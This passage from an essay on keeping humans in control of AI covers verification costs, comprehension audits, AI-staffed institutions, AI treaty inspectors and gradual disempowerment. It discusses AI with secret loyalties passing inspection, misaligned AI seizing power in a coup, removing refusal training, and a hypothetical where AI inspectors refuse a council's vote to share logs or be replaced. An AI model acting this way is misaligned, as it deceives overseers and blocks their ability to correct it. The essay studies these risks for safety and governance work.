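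*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that other controlled experiments have repeatedly found a similar pattern. People perform better while they have AI, but afterwards their unaided ability is no better or is worse, depending a lot on how the AI is designed to help. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society, but it warns that data on AI adoption show much more about how workers use skills they already have than about whether beginners are gaining them. A shortage of trained auditors could therefore develop for years before anyone measured it.

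To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested that they run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or rehearse on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. By the same reasoning, a laboratory whose AI almost never made visible mistakes would need to spend more on training its auditors.

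### An economic model of the gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) combines these pressures in a model that compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having people verify the result. The cost of AI work falls quickly as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, because checking takes human time and experience, and people sometimes have to wait to see how a decision turns out. So the range of tasks AI can do cheaply grows faster than the range people can afford to check, and the share of AI work that people can verify falls.

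An invented example shows how quickly people could fall behind. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 pieces of work this year and people can check them all. If AI output doubles every year and people can check only 10% more each year, then after five years they can check about 1,600 pieces out of 32,000, or 5%. If better tools let people double the amount they check every year, they can still check everything.

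The supply of experts may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer juniors will become senior staff who can judge the AI's work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them.

The model's pessimistic result depends on several assumptions:

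- Checking will keep needing scarce human time, while the cost of AI work keeps falling.
- AI cannot do the checking itself, because it would share the builder's blind spots.
- Beginners need routine work to become experts.
- Companies will use unchecked work because they get the benefits while other people bear much of the risk.

None of these has to hold everywhere. A small, readable proof checker can check a long program without using more human time, if people have the right specification. AI checkers still catch some errors. Companies might check more if the law made them pay for the damage. Catalini and colleagues recommend stronger liability rules, and hope that simulated practice with AI will help people master skills faster. They think the decline will happen if nobody invests in verification, but that people could avoid it.

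Which work people check also matters more than how much they check. They might keep a good deal of control if the 5% included every program that monitors or trains AI, but they would not if it consisted mostly of web pages.

### Examining the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the AI work they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or supply answers.

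The team passes only if at least one member can adequately explain each important part. The team does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can. If the team fails, the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Employees are not punished for failing, so they have less reason to bluff.

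Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well, but when asked about runs that stop early, he wrongly says the program leaves them out of the ranking. The program fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could rank first. The team fails, although somebody had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

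The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. This calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they noticed only half, the chance of finding at least one would be about 90%.

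As with inspecting chips for hidden circuits, random sampling is much weaker when failures are rare. If 5% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 58% chance of finding a failure, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Random audits could therefore reveal that a company was losing its understanding of much of its own work, but they would be a poor way to find a single backdoor. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some cases based on warning signs.

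Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would take about three months and roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, it could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors were bad at spotting ignorance. One way to tell would be to include some people who had only a day to study somebody else's project, and see whether the auditors failed them.

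Even a reliable audit would test whether a team understands its work, not whether the work is right. In a second fictional case, an engineer wrongly dismisses a strange test result but can describe what she did and why, so her team passes. The auditors would also need to be experts, drawn from a pool of skilled people that may be shrinking. But the prospect of an audit would give teams a reason to keep AI's designs simple enough to explain and to make sure junior members learn how the designs work.

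### Whether AI can make auditing easier

Defenders of AI-built systems can reply that people already depend on things no single person understands. Nobody knows every part of an airliner or a national power grid, but engineers keep both fairly safe because each part has specialists who understand it. This kind of shared understanding is acceptable in a comprehension audit. The comparison fails if AI builds parts that no specialist understands, or if a dishonest AI designs a part to get past inspection.

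AI could also make systems easier to audit than the ones people build now. Suppose a bank's payment software has grown to a million lines over 30 years, and the people who wrote most of it have retired. An AI might rewrite it so that 5,000 clear lines contain all the rules about who can move money. Auditors could study those lines closely, and a proof could show that the rest of the program cannot bypass them. The next change would then be easier to audit too, which is the kind of lasting gain that self-reinforcing control needs.

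AI can also teach people to audit. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students received AI-generated code with deliberate errors and said they practised reading, tracing and repairing it. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports that an AI tutor designed to give hints instead of answers reduced the harm to students' learning.

It is less certain that AI explanations help people understand a system better. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026), students said that AI explanations made complex code clearer, but a fluent, wrong explanation might also have made them feel that they understood. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, cite several studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people from trusting AI too much. They use the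 term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified, and warn that this gap can grow while the system seems to work well.

An experiment could measure separately how AI explanations affect auditors' understanding and their confidence. Researchers would plant flaws in several programs and randomly assign auditors to three groups. One group would get no explanation, another would get an accurate AI explanation that did not point out the flaws, and the third would get an explanation that described the program as if it had no flaws. Working without AI, all the auditors would then predict what the program does in new situations, look for flaws, and say how sure they were of each answer.

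Suppose auditors find 40% of the flaws in a program when they have no explanation from the AI. If they find 70% with accurate explanations and still find 40% with misleading ones, the explanations help them think for themselves. If they find only 10% with misleading explanations but are just as confident, they are mostly adopting the AI's view of the program. Accurate explanations might still help them, but only as long as the AI is honest and has not missed the flaw itself. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of AI, on the kinds of systems it builds, would show whether auditing is getting easier.

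## Would institutions built with AI keep humans in control?

Auditors need an organisation to train them, pay them and act on their findings, even long after today's AI is obsolete. Expiring chip licences and agreements to slow development also need a lasting organisation behind them. Human institutions are unreliable over such periods because founders retire, budgets shrink and new leaders want different things. Some researchers think AI could remove most of these weaknesses. An institution staffed by AI that never tired, died or forgot the rules could keep a promise for as long as people wanted, but it might also continue after they wanted it to stop.

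### How an institution could keep its goals

Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history relied on the idea that AI could make a society stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of this idea, which rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, "pretty hand-wavy". Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman then made the case at length in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought released online in 2023. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that an institution could use it to pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely or good.

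In the past, regimes have ended because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or soldiers and officials changed sides. AI staff would not age, and a government that no longer needed human soldiers could not fall to a mutiny. It is unclear how much leaders' ageing matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

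A written constitution cannot settle questions its drafters never considered. An institution could instead store an AI that had discussed many awkward cases with the founders, and restart it whenever a new dilemma arose. To protect the stored AI from damage, the institution could keep several copies and, wherever they differ, use the majority version. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, the majority of three copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect against a local disaster.

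A working AI's goals are harder to keep stable, because the AI has to learn, and learning may change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could often reset each system to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original AI, present the evidence to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. A less informed version could question a more informed one and report any conclusion it would have rejected. If some argument reliably changed the AIs' values, the institution could keep them away from it, or even stop all research in philosophy.

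The institution would also need enough economic and military power to keep anyone from overthrowing it. It could use AI systems to watch for people building dangerous weapons. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall enough to make a separate AI watcher for every person affordable.

They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that the AIs' goals would stay fixed. The tests they describe work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system under test. An institution could guarantee this by never improving its AI and preventing everyone else from building anything better. If it kept building more capable systems, it would, like any developer, face the problem of overseeing a stronger AI.

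An institution could become this stable gradually. It could invest enough to last a few decades, then use those decades to learn how to last a few centuries. Its risk of collapse would then fall over time, much as h(t) must fall for people to keep control forever.

### Promises between rivals

Governments might use such institutions to make promises that their rivals would believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a lead in AI to destroy them, so that they have less reason to attack first. A promise made now reveals little about what a country will do once it is far more powerful, and later leaders may not want to keep it. Spending money to show good intentions does not help much, because a country planning conquest would spend just as much to avoid an early attack. A deposit that the country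 would lose if it broke its promise may work better, but it might have to be enormous.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. As with Carlsmith's treaty between the United States and China, inspections could expose each side's secrets. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could help reduce this risk. He favours many AI systems with limited tasks over a single powerful agent, and would use them to help states build defences and verify one another's activities. His proposals rely on structured transparency, which lets an inspector learn the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. An airport sniffer dog, for example, signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

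But inspectors can check only the AI systems they are shown. Patell and Guest point out that inspectors would have to establish that a country's known systems behave as promised and that it has no secret ones. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so inspectors would also need to know that nobody had altered the model since they tested it. To rule out secret systems, they might have to track a large share of the country's computing hardware.

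### A treaty body with AI inspectors

Suppose 15 countries agree to cap the computation used to train any one model. They declare their data centres and register their chips. At each site, a sealed computer runs an AI inspector that reads the full training logs and compares them with the site's electricity use and the chips' own signed records. It sends out one of three verdicts: "within the limit", "over the limit" or "unclear". A council with one delegate from each country decides how to respond to violations and sends human inspectors to the unclear cases.

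This body could become more stable every year. As the register filled up, a chip with no recorded history would be easier to spot. The inspectors would learn how much electricity each site normally used, and every attempt at cheating they caught would become a test for the next version of the inspector. After watching the others comply for ten years, governments would also have more reason to expect them to keep complying.

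Suppose one government finds a way to disguise a forbidden training run as thousands of small, permitted ones. The trick might fool human inspectors at some sites and not others, but it would work everywhere if every site used a copy of the same AI inspector. The inspection body would then record the false verdicts as examples of normal activity and use them to train next year's inspectors, passing the error on to later generations. Storing perfect copies of the inspector would not help, because every copy would contain the flaw.

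Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ordinary problems have a 4% chance of destroying the treaty in its first year, and that this risk halves every year. The treaty then has a 92% chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a constant 0.5% chance each year that the treaty collapses because somebody exploits a flaw shared by all the inspectors, its chance of lasting 200 years is only 34%. The council could reduce this risk by using inspectors from several developers and by sending people to randomly chosen sites regardless of what the AI reported. AI systems from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the human visits might be the more valuable precaution.

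### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if the treaty lasted, people might not control it. An institution could enforce a rule for a million years against the wishes of everyone alive. Finnveden and colleagues list both democratic decision-making and permanent reverence for a particular religion among the goals that an institution could preserve, and the same methods would work for either.

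People could also lose control even if no rule took it away. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and consent, and that AI removes this need. As Jedlička (2026) summarises the process in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces human workers and takes over economic decisions, AI-generated content reshapes culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy without democratic participation. None of this requires an AI to rebel. In the treaty body, delegates might go on voting for decades while AI systems chose the cases, wrote the briefings and drafted the decisions, and a delegate with doubts would have nobody to check the facts.

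Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that if AI is aligned, this process would take power from most people but not from everyone. People who own capital would still have income when nobody earned wages, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and Davidson sees little reason they would let it happen. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that the process would be gradual enough for people to respond, with help from AI.

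Defenders of the argument answer that people can keep formal power without having real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. People whose AI systems managed all their wealth might end up in a similar position. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which suggests that rulers usually notice when they are losing power and resist.

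Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI would be better than people at getting them what they want. But people would remain in control only if they could take the decisions back.

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out conflict, because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it, such as political movements against AI. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, possibly before it does it. That seems plausible, but a strike is powerful only while somebody needs the strikers' work, so people would have to secure lasting rights before they lost that leverage. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi doubts that people could coordinate well enough, arguing that limiting the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development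 because companies, countries and individuals all compete and would want to use whatever works best.

AI could also make institutions easier to supervise. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) describes how changing one number in a US air pollution standard took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could help courts, legislators and the public question such records and find the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. Delegates to the treaty body could use AI the same way, as long as it was independent of the AI they were checking.

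### Stronger control for fewer people

If Davidson is right that power would become concentrated, human control over AI could keep getting stronger while most people had no share in it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try.

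Even dictators currently depend on soldiers and civil servants who can refuse orders, as a summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that they appear to serve the state but actually serve a conspirator.
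- A few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman AI for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking.

*AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden helped write along with this report, treats the first of these changes as a source of stability. A state with an AI army is safe from mutiny whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship.

In the treaty body, a secret loyalty could make the inspectors approve one government's forbidden training runs while honestly reporting everyone else's. If the inspectors helped build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its malicious code.

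Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Sharing and buying from several providers would partly restore the old check, because a conspirator would again need more than one group to cooperate. But sharing powerful AI also makes it more likely that a careless or hostile group will get it, while limiting it to one trusted project gives that project sole access. The audits would need reliable methods for finding hidden aims, which developers do not yet have.

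A coup might not leave the conspirators in control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the conspirators would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. So h(t) could be high during the takeover, even if it were low once the dictator was established.

### Guarantees that outlast their purpose

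Patell and Guest write that a guarantee could last through many generations of AI only if each system refused to help build a successor that lacked it. They expect this to be extremely difficult, since developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of even one generation. Success would create other dangers. The guarantee would probably involve deliberately suppressing the ability to change an AI's goals, an ability researchers often regard as essential for preventing accidents. Somebody could also use the same method to make a badly chosen or malicious principle permanent.

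Suppose the treaty's founders, worried about espionage, build their inspectors never to reveal more than the verdict, and never to help build an inspector that would. Twenty years later, the council learns that a government may have been disguising its training runs, and votes unanimously to examine the logs. The inspectors refuse to share them or to help design a replacement, just as the founders intended, so the council can no longer correct the founders' mistake.

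One solution would be to make permanent only the procedure for changing everything else. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Christiano's corrigible AI would suit this arrangement, because it would try to keep its successors willing to accept correction.

The procedure would have to be hard to abuse but still usable when the rules needed correcting. Suppose each of the 15 delegates has an independent 20% chance of voting for a harmful amendment and an 80% chance of voting for a necessary one:

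| Votes required | Harmful amendment passes | Necessary amendment fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.0001% | 35% |

The higher threshold blocks almost all harmful amendments, but also about a third of the necessary ones. Both results depend on the delegates judging independently. If they all follow the same AI adviser, which is wrong 20% of the time, harmful amendments pass 20% of the time and necessary ones fail 20% of the time, whichever threshold the council uses.

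The council could also set different voting thresholds for different decisions. It might let any four delegates suspend the AI inspectors but require 12 votes to loosen a limit. During a suspension, all large training runs would stop until people had checked the sites. Mistaken suspensions would be costly but reversible. A suspension could end after 60 days unless a majority renewed it, to prevent four hostile governments from blocking all development.

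Software updates could change the rules without any vote. If a new version of the inspector counted training runs differently, it would in effect amend the treaty. Caputo proposes a legal test, the "material-model-change trigger", for deciding when an update to a government's AI amounts to a change in the rule it applies and must therefore go through a formal process. He would also have courts defer to agencies on the basis of whether they had properly audited their AI, instead of on the basis of their expertise. The treaty body could adopt both ideas, though it would need auditors who did not depend on its own AI.

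None of these procedures works unless the AI systems accept amendments that go against their previous instructions. The council could test this every year by changing a minor rule, replacing the AI inspectors at one site with people for a week, and checking whether the next version of the AI inspector followed the new rule. The exercise would also keep human inspectors in practice. But an AI might accept every minor change and refuse only one that threatened its aims. The test would therefore be better evidence that the institution's staff still knew how to change its rules than that its AI would let them make an important change.
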